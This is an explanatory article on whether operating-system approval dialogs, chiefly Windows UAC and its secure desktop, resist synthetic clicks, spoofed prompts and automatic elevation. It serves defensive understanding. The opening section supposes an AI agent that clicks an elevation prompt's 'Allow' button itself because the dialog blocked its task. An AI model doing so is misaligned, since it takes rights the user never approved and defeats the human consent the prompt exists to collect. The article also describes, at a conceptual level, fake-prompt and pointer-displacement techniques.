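# Trusted-path user interfaces and whether operating-system approval dialogs resist automated input

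## What a trusted path is and what automated input can do

An approval dialog is a window in which an operating system asks a person to allow something risky, such as installing software with administrator rights or letting an app record the screen. Windows, macOS and the Linux desktops all use such dialogs. They also let programs move the pointer and press keys for accessibility, remote support and software testing, so a program may be able to click the approval button itself.

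Suppose someone downloads a small utility, starts it and steps away from the computer. The utility runs with that person's ordinary rights, which do not let it change system files, so it requests administrator rights and the operating system shows a dialog with an "Allow" button. The utility locates the button, moves the pointer there and generates a click. If the system accepts that click, the program has approved its own request without the person seeing the dialog. Malware would do this deliberately, while an AI agent that operates the desktop might do it only because the dialog was blocking its task.

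Windows gives every process an integrity level (low, medium, high or system) that limits what it may do to other processes, and runs the consent dialog at a higher level than ordinary programs. According to Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies*, the purpose is to stop malicious software from simulating the user's input. But assistive technologies, which many disabled people use to read and operate their computers, must be able to reach other programs' windows, so Microsoft has to exempt some software from this restriction.

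### The two directions of a trusted path

Computer security has an old name for what the dialog needs: a trusted path. The US Defense Department defined it in 1985, in the criteria by which it graded the security of computer systems. A trusted path is a mechanism through which a person at a terminal communicates directly with the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce the system's security policy. Only the person or the trusted computing base can activate the mechanism, and untrusted software cannot imitate it. ("Untrusted" is no insult here. The downloaded utility counts as untrusted even if it is perfectly honest, because the system's security does not rest on it.)

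The Department required a trusted path only in its higher classes. Class B2 required one for login, and only the user could open it. Class B3 extended the requirement to any occasion that calls for a positive connection between the user and the trusted computing base, such as a change of security level, and let the trusted computing base open the path as well. The path also had to be logically isolated and impossible to mistake for another. Modern approval dialogs resemble the B3 case in which the system opens the path. This case is harder because the user only sees a window appear, which any program can produce, whereas a user who opens the path knows they have done so.

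The definition contains two guarantees. The first is that the operating system drew the dialog the person sees, and that the dialog describes the request truthfully. The second is that the answer the operating system receives came from the person, not from a program.

Either guarantee can fail while the other holds. A fake password box breaks the guarantee to the person without involving a real dialog. The utility's click on "Allow" breaks the guarantee to the machine, even though the dialog is real. The two failures need different remedies. A filter that discards every software-generated click does not stop a program from drawing a lookalike window. A special border that no program can draw helps people spot the lookalike, but it does not block generated clicks.

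### The secure attention key

The simplest working example of a trusted path starts with a secure attention key, a key combination that only the operating system can receive. On Windows, it is Ctrl+Alt+Del. It protects against an old attack in which a program displays a copy of the sign-in screen and waits for somebody to type a password. If people press Ctrl+Alt+Del first, the attack fails because the program never receives the combination and Windows shows the real sign-in screen. Microsoft concluded in its Windows 2000 documentation that a password typed after the combination goes only to Windows.

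Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Windows startup* explains that Winlogon, the Windows component that handles sign-in, reserves the key combination by registering it during initialization, before any other application can hook it. When somebody presses the keys, Winlogon switches the display to its own separate desktop for sign-in and other secure dialogs.

The sequence can use a device's physical buttons instead of a keyboard. Microsoft's *How does Windows decide what instructions to provide for unlocking the PC?* (2022) explains how Windows chooses which instructions to display when an administrator requires the sequence. If the device has a power button and a volume-down button, the person presses both. Otherwise, if the device has a Windows key on its bezel, the person presses that key with the power button. Ctrl+Alt+Del also works on either kind of device if it has a keyboard.

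Linux has a more drastic version. Morton (2001), in *Linux Secure Attention Key (SAK) handling*, described a key that kills every program that could be posing as a login screen, which in practice means every program with the system console open. Morton listed some legitimate programs that this kills, including a mouse daemon, a task scheduler and, on one prominent distribution, all the background services launched by the startup scripts. The key also kills a running X server (the program that draws the graphical screen), which then restarts. Only the superuser can reprogram the key. Morton added that people said the Linux key fell short of what "C2 level" systems require, and that he did not know why. The 1985 criteria did not require a trusted path at C2.

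Both designs depend on the user. Morton wrote that users need to learn to press the key before logging in, and the key does not protect anyone who forgets. Windows also lets administrators drop the requirement, since some people with physical impairments cannot easily press three keys at once. Microsoft's *Interactive logon* states that without the combination, malware that looks like the sign-in box can capture passwords. By default, Windows 2000 Professional required the combination only when the computer joined a company domain.

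A further exception, which matters more for automated input, is that some programs can simulate Ctrl+Alt+Del, even though only Windows can receive it. According to Microsoft's *SendSAS function (sas.h)*, a program can do this if it runs as a service or carries the UI Access flag, which exempts approved accessibility programs from some of the limits on controlling other windows. Such an accessibility program must be digitally signed and located in a protected folder. The computer's policy must also permit the simulation. If that policy is not configured, only accessibility programs already running on the secure desktop can simulate the sequence, according to the copy of the policy text in *Disable or enable software Secure Attention Sequence*.

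### Where software can join the input stream

Synthetic input consists of clicks and keystrokes that come from software rather than a physical device. When someone presses a key, the keyboard signals its driver, the driver passes an event to the display system, the display system chooses which window receives it, and the application in that window responds. Software can insert synthetic input at almost any of these stages, and the privilege it needs depends mostly on the stage.

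The last stage is the easiest to reach. Windows notifies applications of many events through messages, and one program can send a message directly to another program's window. The main obstacle is User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI). Microsoft's *SendMessage function (winuser.h)* states that, under UIPI, a process can send messages only to processes of equal or lower integrity level. Most programs that a user starts run at medium level, so they can send messages to each other without any special privilege. UIPI therefore doesn't protect an approval dialog drawn by one medium-level application from another medium-level application.

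A program can also inject events earlier, into the keyboard or mouse stream itself. On Windows, the SendInput function does this. Raymond Chen (2010), in *How do I simulate input without SendInput?*, called it a back door into the mechanism that keyboard and mouse drivers use to report user input. Chen was answering a developer who wanted several users to work in several applications at once and had found that posting input messages to windows did not work. SendInput could not do this either, because it adds events at the bottom of the input stack and does not control where they go. Higher layers determine the destination, just as they do for a real key press.

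Injecting input doesn't require administrator rights, but UIPI also restricts it to targets of equal or lower integrity level, according to Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)*. When UIPI blocks a message, the sender gets an "access denied" error, but when it blocks an automation program's injected input, neither the function's return value nor the error code identifies UIPI as the cause.

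Accessibility interfaces let a program operate controls without imitating an input device. The operating system exposes each window as a tree of labelled elements, and a program can look up a button by name and press it. Apple's *Automating the User Interface*, an archived guide for Mac scripters, shows a script that finds a button in Safari's toolbar by its accessibility description and clicks it without using screen coordinates. macOS blocks this by default. The user has to grant each app the Accessibility permission, and a script without it gets an error. On Windows the usual limit is again the integrity level. Power Automate, Microsoft's desktop automation tool, runs with the rights of whoever starts it. Microsoft explains that it cannot operate an application started as administrator unless the user turns on a mode that gives its automation component UI Access.

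An accessibility interface lets a program read interface elements as well as operate them. The program can get a dialog's text and button names from the same tree it uses to press the buttons, whereas a program that only injects clicks needs another way to find out what is on the screen.

Virtual devices add events at the other end of the input stream, near the hardware. On Linux, a kernel module called uinput lets a process create a keyboard or mouse that exists only in software, and the kernel delivers the device's events to other programs and to its own components, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *uinput module*. The virtual keyboard or mouse appears as a device to everything above the kernel. Using uinput normally requires root access, according to *Exploring the Fragmentation of Wayland, an xdotool adventure*, an account of porting a Linux automation tool.

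That requirement, though, depends only on the permissions of a single device file, which installers can change. Snapcraft's *uinput interface*, documentation for a Linux packaging system, reports that some third-party software makes the file writable by every user. It describes this as unsafe on most systems because any user could then inject input into the kernel, but Snapcraft's software does not change these permissions.

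The dictation app Spokenly has to type into other applications and detect its shortcut key whichever window is in front. So its deb and rpm packages install a rule that gives the logged-in user and members of one group read and write access to the virtual-device file, and read access to the files of the physical input devices. Ordinary Linux file permissions apply to users and groups and do not distinguish between two programs that the same user runs, so other unconfined programs belonging to that user can also create a virtual keyboard and read what the user types on the real one.

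Synthetic input can come from a real person using remote-control software. The program on the controlled machine receives that person's keystrokes over a network and replays them locally, typically from a service that an administrator installed or in a session that the local user accepted. The machine receives the same data whether a technician or a script is typing. According to Teradici's *Enable Software Secure Attention Sequence (SAS)*, remote users of Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2 cannot send Ctrl+Alt+Del until an administrator changes the policy to let services simulate it. A strict rule against synthetic input would block remote users as well as malware, which is a large part of why the exceptions exist.

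### A click, a secret and a body at a sensor

Dialogs differ in what they ask for, and the answers are worth different amounts as evidence.

A click does not show who or what produced it unless the system can trace the event to a physical device or has blocked the ways software could have sent it.

A password shows that whoever answered the dialog knew a secret. Requiring one stops the utility in the opening example, which can press "Allow" but has no password to type. It does not stop a program that can generate keystrokes and has already learned the password from a settings file or an earlier fake prompt. Passwords also make the machine-to-person guarantee more important, because typing a password into a counterfeit dialog gives the program behind it the means to answer every genuine dialog that follows, while clicking "Allow" in one gives away very little.

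A sensor can show that someone was physically present. Fingerprint readers do this, and older versions of Windows had a cruder method, which treated inserting a smart card as an attention event, like pressing Ctrl+Alt+Del. Microsoft's *Sending Messages to the GINA* lists both event types (GINA was the replaceable sign-in component of those versions). Injected clicks and keystrokes cannot insert a card or put a finger on a reader, so presence is the strongest of the three against synthetic input, provided that ordinary programs cannot forge the sensor's report. It still doesn't show that the person understood the request. If a program can get its own request displayed under another program's name, the person will give a real fingerprint for the wrong request.

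### Four questions to ask of any prompt

The strength of an approval dialog comes down to four questions:

1. Can a program read the prompt?
2. Can a program answer it?
3. Can a program imitate it, or make a genuine one carry a misleading label?
4. Can a program get the same result without it?

Reading is a risk because a program that can read the prompt can detect when it appears and where its buttons are, and may pick up whatever else it displays. The utility and the coffee break are an example of answering, the fake sign-in box is an example of imitation, and the fingerprint given for the wrong request is an example of mislabelling. The last question is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with the dialog's design. If a program can edit the file where the system records its permissions, or can steer another program that already has the permission, the quality of the dialog doesn't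 matter.

### Window systems that began with a trusted path

The window system for EROS, an experimental operating system, shows how designers can answer all four well when they are free to start over. Shapiro, Vanderburgh and colleagues (2004), in *Design of the EROS Trusted Window System*, argued that X11 (the long-standing Unix window system) and Microsoft Windows had both inherited their assumptions from the Xerox Alto, an early single-user computer on which it was reasonable to assume that programs were not hostile to each other. The EROS window system isolates every application by default, so a program can neither observe nor affect another program's session and cannot read a prompt there.

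EROS controls access through capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each grant the right to perform particular operations. The processes that handle the physical keyboard and mouse hold one kind of capability to the display server, and applications hold another, so an application's requests cannot pass for keystrokes. EROS also requires an identifiable user action behind any transfer of data between applications. When a person pastes with the mouse, the display server allows it only if the click fell in a region marked for pasting and a distinctive cursor had been visible there for a minimum time. The minimum time prevents a program from gaining an accidental authorization by moving its windows under the pointer.

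Preventing imitation of trusted prompts took more work. Shapiro and colleagues pointed out that an application can defeat the common approach of dimming every window except the trusted one by drawing a fake trusted window inside its own and dimming the rest of itself to match. When EROS shows a genuine trusted prompt, it tints all other windows red. The display server also reserves a band along the bottom of the screen for its own labels and marks that band distinctively while the prompt is active.

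Few prompts in EROS need a trusted path. A program can forge the look of a "Save As" dialog, but doing so gives it no access to the user's files, because only the real dialog holds the capability to the file system. By applying this pattern widely, Shapiro and colleagues were left with just three uses for a trusted path: password prompts, passphrases for cryptographic keys, and login.

The whole window system had under 4,500 lines of code, about a tenth of the size of Trusted X, an earlier secure version of X. The paper offers little evidence that the system was usable. In its usability test, a co-author's four-year-old son drew a picture in a paint program, and the paper calls the result inconclusive. Few common applications ran on EROS at the time, and a hostile program could still exhaust the display server's memory by opening too many windows.

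Nitpicker, which Norman Feske and Christian Helmuth of the Technical University of Dresden presented in 2005, had only about 1,500 lines of code. To make up for the shortage of applications, it ran existing X11 programs alongside protected ones and labeled the windows to show which was which. The makers of mainstream desktops could not start from scratch. They already had millions of users and a great deal of software that relied on access to other programs' windows, and they had to fit a trusted path around that software.

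## The secure desktop behind Windows elevation prompts

Microsoft took on that job with Windows Vista, which reached customers in late 2006 and early 2007. Windows XP had made every account an administrator account by default because so much older software failed without administrator rights, so developers had little reason to write programs that needed fewer rights. Adware and rootkits proliferated as a result, according to *Evolving the Windows 11 User Model*, a history by one of Microsoft's security teams.

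Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), which runs programs with ordinary rights even when an administrator starts them. UAC shows a dialog for approval before starting a program with administrator rights, which Microsoft calls elevation.

### One elevation, step by step

Windows gives every process an access token, which records the process's rights. When an administrator signs in, Windows creates two tokens, one with full administrator rights and one without them, and uses the weaker one to start Explorer, the program that draws the taskbar and icons. Programs inherit the token of whatever started them. Explorer directly or indirectly starts nearly everything the user runs, so nearly everything runs without administrator rights, according to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*. A standard user, whose account isn't an administrator account, never gets the stronger token.

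Suppose a script with ordinary rights launches an installer that needs administrator rights. Microsoft's *UAC Architecture* describes the first half of what happens next, and the Microsoft engineer Mark Russinovich describes the second half in *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control*.

1. The script calls ShellExecute, the Windows function for opening files and programs, which calls CreateProcess, the function that starts a process. CreateProcess checks what the installer needs. Newer programs declare this in a manifest, a short XML file. For older ones, Windows consults a compatibility database and looks for signs such as the word "setup" in the file name. The script's token is too weak, so CreateProcess fails with the error ERROR_ELEVATION_REQUIRED.
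2. ShellExecute recognizes the error and passes the request to the Application Information service, a background component of Windows.
3. The service starts a program called Consent.exe, which takes a picture of the screen, dims it, switches the display to the secure desktop and shows the elevation dialog in front of the picture.
4. The user answers. After a "no", the script gets an "access denied" error. After a "yes", the service starts the installer with the full administrator token, and the display switches back.

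The dimmed desktop behind the dialog is a still picture, and the real windows are out of view on another desktop. The script never holds the administrator token, because the service starts the installer on its behalf. Windows prompts for approval once per process rather than for each action, so the installer does everything that follows with administrator rights, and the programs it starts inherit those rights without another prompt.

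### What a desktop object keeps out

In the technical sense, a Windows desktop is an object that contains a display surface and its windows, menus and hooks (functions that programs install to intercept messages meant for windows). A signed-in user normally has three desktops: one for ordinary work, one for secure screen savers, and one called Winlogon, which Windows uses for sign-in and after Ctrl+Alt+Del. Only one desktop at a time is visible and receives input. The elevation dialog also appears on the Winlogon desktop, which people call the secure desktop.

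According to Microsoft's *Desktops*, Windows messages and hooks do not cross from one desktop to another. A program on the ordinary desktop therefore can't send a message to the dialog's "Yes" button or intercept keys typed into its password box.

Each Windows desktop has an access list, much as a file does. Microsoft's *Desktop Security and Access Rights* lists separate rights for reading a desktop's objects, creating windows, installing hooks, and recording or playing back input. The secure desktop, named Winlogon, grants access to very few accounts, chiefly Local System, under which Windows runs many of its own services. Programs that the user starts don't run under those accounts, so they can't open the secure desktop. They also can't switch the display away from it while it is active.

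That leaves input injected lower down, with a function such as SendInput, which UIPI keeps away from the consent dialog.

Microsoft has also closed a smaller opening, the clipboard that programs on the ordinary desktop share. Current versions of Windows do not let anyone paste its contents on the secure desktop, so users can't paste a long password from a password manager.

### One installer at four notification levels

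A slider with four positions in the Windows settings controls how much of this protection applies. The table shows what happens at each position when the script launches its installer, assuming Microsoft's default policies and an installer that isn't part of Windows.

| Slider position | Administrator | Standard user |
|---|---|---|
| Always notify | Prompt on the secure desktop; a click is enough | Prompt on the secure desktop; needs an administrator's password |
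| Notify only when programs try to make changes (default) | Prompt on the secure desktop; a click is enough | Prompt on the secure desktop; needs an administrator's password |
| The same, without dimming the desktop | Prompt on the ordinary desktop; a click is enough | Needs an administrator's password; the desktop depends on a policy |
| Never notify | No prompt; Windows approves the request | No prompt; Windows refuses the request |

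The top two rows are identical because their levels differ only in how they treat Windows's own settings and tools, which an administrator can mostly open without a prompt at the default level.

At the bottom position of the UAC slider, a script run by an administrator installs its software with full rights and without anyone needing to be present, but the same script fails when a standard user runs it. In Windows 7, this position turned UAC off altogether. Now the UAC service keeps running, and turning it off completely requires a separate policy.

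The entry in the third row is uncertain because two Microsoft pages describe the default prompt for standard users differently. *UAC Group Policy Settings and Registry Key Settings* lists a password prompt "on the secure desktop", while the *User Account Control* page on the standard-user prompt lists a password prompt without specifying a desktop. Windows has overlapping policies for the secure desktop, and requiring it in any one of them overrides the others. So if the first page is right, the prompt stays on the secure desktop for standard users even when the slider is in the third position.

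The overlap was unplanned and resulted from the Windows 7 schedule. According to Microsoft, the developers had added secure-desktop options to the newer policies and stopped using the old one. They then found accessibility problems in some cases when the secure desktop wasn't used, and they brought back the old policy because that was the quickest fix so late in the project.

Organizations can also make administrators enter a password at the prompt instead of clicking, or have Windows refuse every elevation request from a standard user. Microsoft recommends refusing these requests, so that anyone who needs administrator rights has to sign in to an administrator account.

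Microsoft advises choosing the third position only on computers that take a long time to dim the desktop. UIPI still blocks clicks from ordinary programs at that setting, but Microsoft's *New UAC Technologies for Windows Vista* explains that UIPI doesn't control painting. A program with few rights can draw over the window of a program with more rights, including the elevation prompt when it appears on the ordinary desktop.

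### False prompts and displaced pointers

Early test versions of Vista showed the prompt as a normal window next to whatever had caused it. *User Account Control Prompts on the Secure Desktop*, written in May 2006 by a program manager on the UAC team who signed himself Jim, explains why the second beta moved the prompt to the secure desktop.

Jim described two attacks. In the first, a malicious installer requests elevation and then covers the real dialog with its own version, so that the request seems to come from Windows Update. In the second, a program hides the real mouse pointer and draws a false one some distance away. The user aims at "Cancel", but the real pointer is over "Allow". Neither attack works on the secure desktop, because the program cannot draw there.

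The pointer attack involves no synthetic input. A person presses the mouse button, so a system that checked the origin of every click would accept this one. This is a large part of the case for a separate desktop, which protects what the person sees as much as what the system receives. In a second article, published in 2009, Russinovich said the main reason for the separate desktop was to prevent false labels.

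The secure desktop doesn't prevent programs from imitating the prompt. Within a day or so, readers of Jim's post asked what would stop a program from taking a screenshot, dimming it, and drawing a fake dialog on top. The team conceded that the prompt could still be imitated, but said that malware gains no elevated rights by doing so.

Clicking "Yes" in a fake consent prompt does not grant elevation, because only the program that drew the prompt receives the click. The Application Information service, which starts elevated programs, receives no request. If the program then makes a real request, Windows shows the real prompt and the user has to decide again.

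A password is different because the program can keep it. Microsoft says the malware still doesn't gain elevated rights, and that other protections limit what it can do with a stolen password. But Russinovich wrote that malware with an administrator's credentials can get into the administrator's account and infect it. The two statements are compatible up to a point. A program that knows the password still can't type it into the real dialog, because it can't reach the secure desktop, but it can use the password elsewhere.

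Microsoft recommends standard accounts as the safer choice, but their users regularly type an administrator's password into a window they cannot easily verify. A Windows policy called "Require trusted path for credential entry" addresses this by requiring the user to press the secure attention key, Ctrl+Alt+Del, to reach the password dialog. Russinovich recommended the policy to security-conscious home users, but it is off by default.

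### Automatic elevation and its critics

Vista prompted administrators even when they had just clicked on a Windows setting themselves, which many found absurd. Microsoft's stated primary reason was that Explorer runs with ordinary rights, so any other program with ordinary rights can send it synthetic keystrokes. Windows therefore can't tell whether a request that comes through Explorer started with a person or a program.

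Windows 7 stopped showing the prompt for many of its own components at the new default level. Russinovich's *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* lists the conditions for this automatic elevation. The program must be in a folder that standard users can't modify and carry the signature that Microsoft reserves for code included with Windows, which excludes even Microsoft Office. An ordinary program file must also be marked as eligible in its manifest or appear on a fixed list. Task Manager qualifies, but the command prompt doesn't because it runs whatever script it receives.

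Some users wanted to add their own programs to the list. Microsoft refused, arguing that developers would have their installers add programs to the list instead of fixing those programs to run with ordinary rights.

Critics saw that the original problem remained, because ordinary programs could still influence the Windows components that now elevated silently. A reader of the Windows 7 development blog asked for one exception to silent elevation, a warning whenever anything tried to change the notification level. In Microsoft's *UAC feedback and follow up*, the developers agreed to run the UAC settings panel at high integrity before the final release, so that ordinary programs could not send it synthetic input.

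Russinovich acknowledged that software with ordinary rights could use automatic elevation to gain administrator rights. But he argued that this took deliberate effort, and that no legitimate developer would prefer it to fixing the program. Malware authors would make the effort, but they could also compromise an elevation that the user had approved, so he considered the new default "no more or less secure" than "Always notify".

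That argument has weakened over time. It compares what a determined attacker could achieve in principle, and leaves out how much easier the attack becomes when no prompt has to appear. Microsoft's own history reports that by early 2025 a public collection listed some 79 ways around UAC, and it cites data linking such techniques to at least seven identified attack groups and more than 40 kinds of malware. Not all of these techniques depend on automatic elevation, but a member of the same security team, writing as spoofy (2025), called automatic elevation "a huge hole in the Windows security model" in *Evolving the Windows User Model*. Administrator protection, a newer and optional mode, removes nearly all automatic elevation.

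### What Microsoft promises

Since Vista, Microsoft has consistently answered reports of such flaws by saying that UAC is not a security boundary. A security boundary is a separation whose failures the vendor commits to fix as vulnerabilities. Russinovich called elevations "conveniences", and in a blog post quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft: UAC not a Security Feature* he wrote that possible attacks on them, "regardless of ease or scope, are not security bugs".

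Microsoft initially wanted Vista to have an impermeable barrier between ordinary and elevated programs, but gave up that goal for usability and compatibility. When an administrator approves an elevation, the elevated program runs under the same account as the ordinary ones and reads the same personal settings, which ordinary programs can change. People expect programs to share these settings because they want their preferences and extensions to work everywhere.

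Elevating with another account's password avoids the shared settings, but the elevated and unelevated programs still run in one sign-in session and share some objects in memory, so Russinovich did not count it as a security boundary either. He advised anyone who wanted one to switch to a separate administrator session for administrative work.

Microsoft's servicing criteria, last revised in May 2026, still classify UAC as a "defense-in-depth" feature. UAC's stated goal is to prevent unwanted system-wide changes without an administrator's consent. The entry lists no intention to issue security updates for it and no bounty for reporting flaws in it. By contrast, Microsoft commits to fixing failures in the separation between users or between sign-in sessions, which fits Russinovich's advice.

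The criteria don't mention the secure desktop, and components they don't mention are not security boundaries by default. A flaw that let an ordinary program tamper with a Local System process might still count as a failure of some other boundary.

### Hardening in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft has made repairs even without a promise. Until August 2025, authentication data that survived a restart could allow elevated operations without the user's approval. Microsoft responded by tying such data more closely to the machine's identity and current state. In *Hardening administrative actions*, Ajmani (2026) presented this as part of a wider effort to reduce elevation without explicit consent.

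The change causes problems for organizations that set up computers by copying one installation to many machines without the step that gives each copy its own identity. These copies now reject one another's authentication, which can break file sharing and Remote Desktop between them. The supported solution is to rebuild them. An organization that needs more time can get a temporary setting from Microsoft's support staff if it certifies that it will finish rebuilding by the end of 2027. While the setting is active, Windows records a warning in the event log that it is explicitly allowing a UAC bypass.

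Windows Installer, which installs and repairs many programs, began asking for credentials before repairs in September 2024. In August 2025, Microsoft enforced this more strictly to fix a vulnerability in the installer, and standard users then met prompts and errors in everyday work. Office Professional Plus 2010, for instance, failed while configuring itself. Microsoft's *Unexpected UAC prompts when running MSI repair operations* (2025) describes how the company narrowed the rule twice, first to packages that contain actions needing elevated rights and then, from late October, to repairs that run those actions. Administrators can exempt particular products, though Microsoft warns that this removes the protection for those products.

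Both fixes broke software that people relied on, the same conflict that ended the plan for a boundary in Vista.

In a January 2026 update, Microsoft also added a prompt that appeared when users opened the Storage page in Settings, as Neowin's *Windows 11 quietly gets a new security feature to protect system files* reported. The stated purpose was to let only authorized users reach system files.

### The four questions

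A program running with the user's rights cannot read an elevation prompt on the secure desktop. It may be able to detect that a prompt is showing, because it may have made the request itself. On the ordinary desktop, the prompt shares the screen surface with every other program, so software that captures the screen can also capture the prompt.

An ordinary program can't answer an elevation prompt, wherever the prompt appears. At the "Never notify" setting, there is no prompt for an administrator's programs to answer. According to the replies under Jim's post, the prompt also appears over Remote Desktop, so the click may come from another machine.

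A program can imitate the elevation prompt and may capture a password that way. Changing the details shown on a real prompt is harder, because Windows takes them from the program file and its signature. The dialog has a gray background for Windows components and verified publishers, and a yellow one for unsigned or untrusted programs.

Even an accurate label can mislead users. For unsigned software, the dialog shows little more than a file name, and a malicious file can have the same name as the one the user meant to run. The dialog also identifies only the main program file. It does not show what the program will do or which additional code libraries it will load.

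Alun Jones, one of Jim's readers, predicted that a prompt's timing could also mislead people. If a small background program made a request while they were working in a large window, they would connect the request with that window. Jim's team hoped that a prompt with no visible parent window would make people suspicious. They were expecting a lot from users, most of whom don't read the prompts at all, according to Russinovich.

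On an administrator account, a program can often gain elevated rights without a prompt, through automatic elevation or by influencing a program that the user has already elevated. A standard account protects considerably better against this. Petri's *User Account Control* points out that Windows components do not elevate automatically there, and that the user can't weaken the UAC settings. But Russinovich observed that malware can do most of what its authors want without any elevation. With ordinary rights, it can steal or delete all of the user's files, start itself at every sign-in and make the computer part of a botnet.

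## Windows accessibility tools and Administrator protection

After the user approves an installer's request for elevation, Windows switches from the secure desktop back to the ordinary one, where the installer opens its window alongside programs with fewer rights. The secure desktop no longer offers any protection at that point. If one of those programs could press the buttons in the installer's window, it could use administrator rights without triggering a prompt, so Windows also needs a barrier between programs that share a desktop.

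### A medium-integrity program and a high-integrity window

Before Vista, Windows had no such barrier. Any process on a user's desktop could control any window there, even one belonging to a service with full system rights, according to Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero. A program with few rights could use the service's window to make the service act for it. The usual fix for this "shatter attack" was to remove the window from the privileged program.

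Vista separated services from users' programs by no longer running both on the same desktop. That approach doesn't suit UAC, which deliberately puts programs with different rights on one desktop. An elevated installer, for example, has to show a window that the user can operate. For elevated programs, Vista relied on integrity levels and UIPI instead.

Windows stores a process's integrity level in its access token. The level does not depend only on the account, so two programs started by the same person can have different levels. Suppose an administrator opens a note-taking app normally and a command prompt with elevation. The app runs at medium level and the command prompt at high. If the app could send keystrokes to the command prompt, it could run commands with administrator rights. Windows blocks the keystrokes because the app's level is lower. It also stops the app from installing a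 hook in the command prompt. A lower-level process can send only a short list of permitted messages to a higher-level one.

UIPI applies the same rule regardless of why a program sends a message or whether the user wanted it to. This makes the rule simple to enforce, but it also blocks accessibility tools that some people need to use a computer.

### Why a screen reader needs an exemption

A screen reader speaks the text of a window aloud and lets its user operate the controls from the keyboard. If a blind administrator runs one at medium integrity level and then elevates an installer, UIPI stops the screen reader from reading the installer's window and from pressing "Next". The user then can't complete the installation they approved.

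Microsoft's solution was the UI Access flag in a process's access token. A program with the flag can send messages to windows above its own integrity level, which is enough to read them and press their buttons. The flag alone does not let it install hooks that could run its own code inside those higher-level programs.

A program cannot set the flag on itself. The Application Information service, the component that also starts elevated programs, sets it when it launches a program that meets three conditions:

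1. The program's manifest must ask for UI Access. If the manifest leaves the attribute out, Microsoft treats it as "false".
2. The program must carry a digital signature that leads back to a root certificate the computer trusts.
3. The program must be in a folder that only administrators can write to, such as Program Files or most of the Windows folder.

The manifest is a declaration that any developer can write. The signature identifies the program's publisher and shows that nobody has altered the program since it was signed. It needn't come from Microsoft, and Google Project Zero points out that an ordinary code-signing certificate is enough. The location requirement probably provides the most protection, because somebody with administrator rights must have put the program there. Organizations can switch off this requirement with a policy.

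A remote-support or automation tool can meet the three conditions as easily as a screen reader can, because the conditions do not depend on the program's purpose.

Windows shows no consent prompt when it starts a program with UI Access. It could hardly do otherwise, since some users would need the program in order to answer the prompt. The consent in this design is the administrator's decision to install the program, which may be years old. (On macOS, by contrast, the user has to permit each such app by name.)

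A program that can operate elevated windows is a target for attackers, so the service also raises the program's integrity level. An accessibility tool runs at high level when an administrator's ordinary program launches it. When a standard user's program launches it, its level goes up by only 16, on a scale where medium and high are 4,096 apart. That is still enough to stop medium-level programs from opening the tool's process to read or change it.

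### The policy that moves prompts off the secure desktop

UI Access helps with windows on the ordinary desktop. The elevation prompt is normally somewhere else, and that causes trouble for remote support.

Suppose an office worker with a standard account asks the help desk for a new printer driver. A technician connects with Windows Remote Assistance, which shows them the worker's screen, and starts the installation. The prompt appears on the worker's secure desktop, where the technician can't see it, and the technician's session pauses. Approval requires an administrator's password, which the technician knows but the worker doesn't.

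Remote Assistance has a check box for this situation, "Allow IT Expert to respond to User Account Control prompts". But according to Microsoft, selecting it triggers another elevation prompt on the secure desktop, and a standard user can't answer that one either.

When enabled, the policy "Allow UIAccess applications to prompt for elevation without using the secure desktop" avoids this problem by letting a UI Access program turn off the secure desktop for a standard user's elevation prompts. The prompt then appears on the ordinary desktop, where the technician can see it and type the password. The policy doesn't affect prompts for administrators, and it has no effect if an organization has set Windows to refuse standard users' elevation requests.

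The policy is off by default on client computers and servers, and Microsoft recommends leaving it off. Showing the prompt on the ordinary desktop raises the risk that a malicious program will intercept what passes between the dialog and the user, which in this example includes an administrator's password. The permission extends to every UI Access program on the computer, though Microsoft says the main use is Remote Assistance. The setting dates back to Vista and is still in the newer list in Microsoft's *User Account Control group policy and registry key settings*.

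An organization that needs remote support must either accept prompts that the technician can't reach or turn off the secure desktop for users who have to type passwords. Those users have the most to lose from a prompt that other programs can interact with.

### A separate administrator for each elevation

Under UAC, an administrator's ordinary and elevated programs run under one account and share its settings, which is why Microsoft gave up on a security boundary in Vista. UI Access and its policy don't change this arrangement, but Administrator protection, an optional mode of Windows 11, does.

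With Administrator protection on, an administrator who signs in receives a token without administrator rights. If the script from the earlier example launches its installer again, Windows asks the user to authorize the request. If the user agrees, Windows makes a token from a hidden administrator account that it manages, such as admin_BobFoo for a user called BobFoo, and gives the token to the installer. Windows creates this account the first time the user approves an elevation. When the installer's process ends, Windows destroys the token, and the next request requires authorization again.

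Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) describes this as just-in-time elevation. The token lasts as long as the process does, so an elevated command prompt left open all day holds administrator rights all day.

The hidden account has no password for malware to steal. spoofy, the former Microsoft security engineer, explained that only certain Windows processes may sign in as the hidden account. Windows checks that the request comes from a process with system rights and that the program is on a fixed list. The list check is an extra precaution that Microsoft doesn't count as a boundary.

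The separate account has its own profile, with its own folders and its own part of the registry, the database where Windows keeps settings. An ordinary program can therefore no longer influence an elevated one by editing settings that both read.

People will notice the separation in daily use. Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) gives the example of Notepad, which stays in its light theme when elevated even if the user has chosen the dark one. A document saved from an elevated program goes by default into the hidden account's Documents folder, where the user may have trouble finding it. Microsoft doesn't support running Visual Studio with elevation in this mode, partly because extensions installed in one account are missing from the other. Microsoft refused to give up shared preferences and extensions in Vista twenty years ago, but has now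 done so, at least for those who turn the mode on.

Administrator protection also removes automatic elevation, except for programs in two registry lists of programs to run at startup, which only an administrator can edit. According to spoofy, the change affects 23 programs and roughly 92 software interfaces that used to elevate silently. Users will see more prompts than before, though fewer than in Vista, because Microsoft has since changed many common tasks so that they don't need elevation.

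Before releasing Administrator protection, Microsoft tested the design against the 79 known ways around UAC, and it fully or partly blocked all but one. The test used older techniques, and the number that were only partly blocked is unknown. Google Project Zero later reported nine ways around Administrator protection, five of which stemmed from UI Access, and Microsoft has since fixed all nine. Under Administrator protection, Windows now starts UI Access programs with a reduced copy of the hidden account's token, so these programs no longer share the user's profile.

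### Where the prompt appears and what Windows Hello proves

By default, Windows sends all elevation requests to the secure desktop, whatever the other prompt settings are. A request under Administrator protection is an elevation request, so its prompt should also appear there by default. The policy for remote helpers shouldn't change this, since it covers only standard users.

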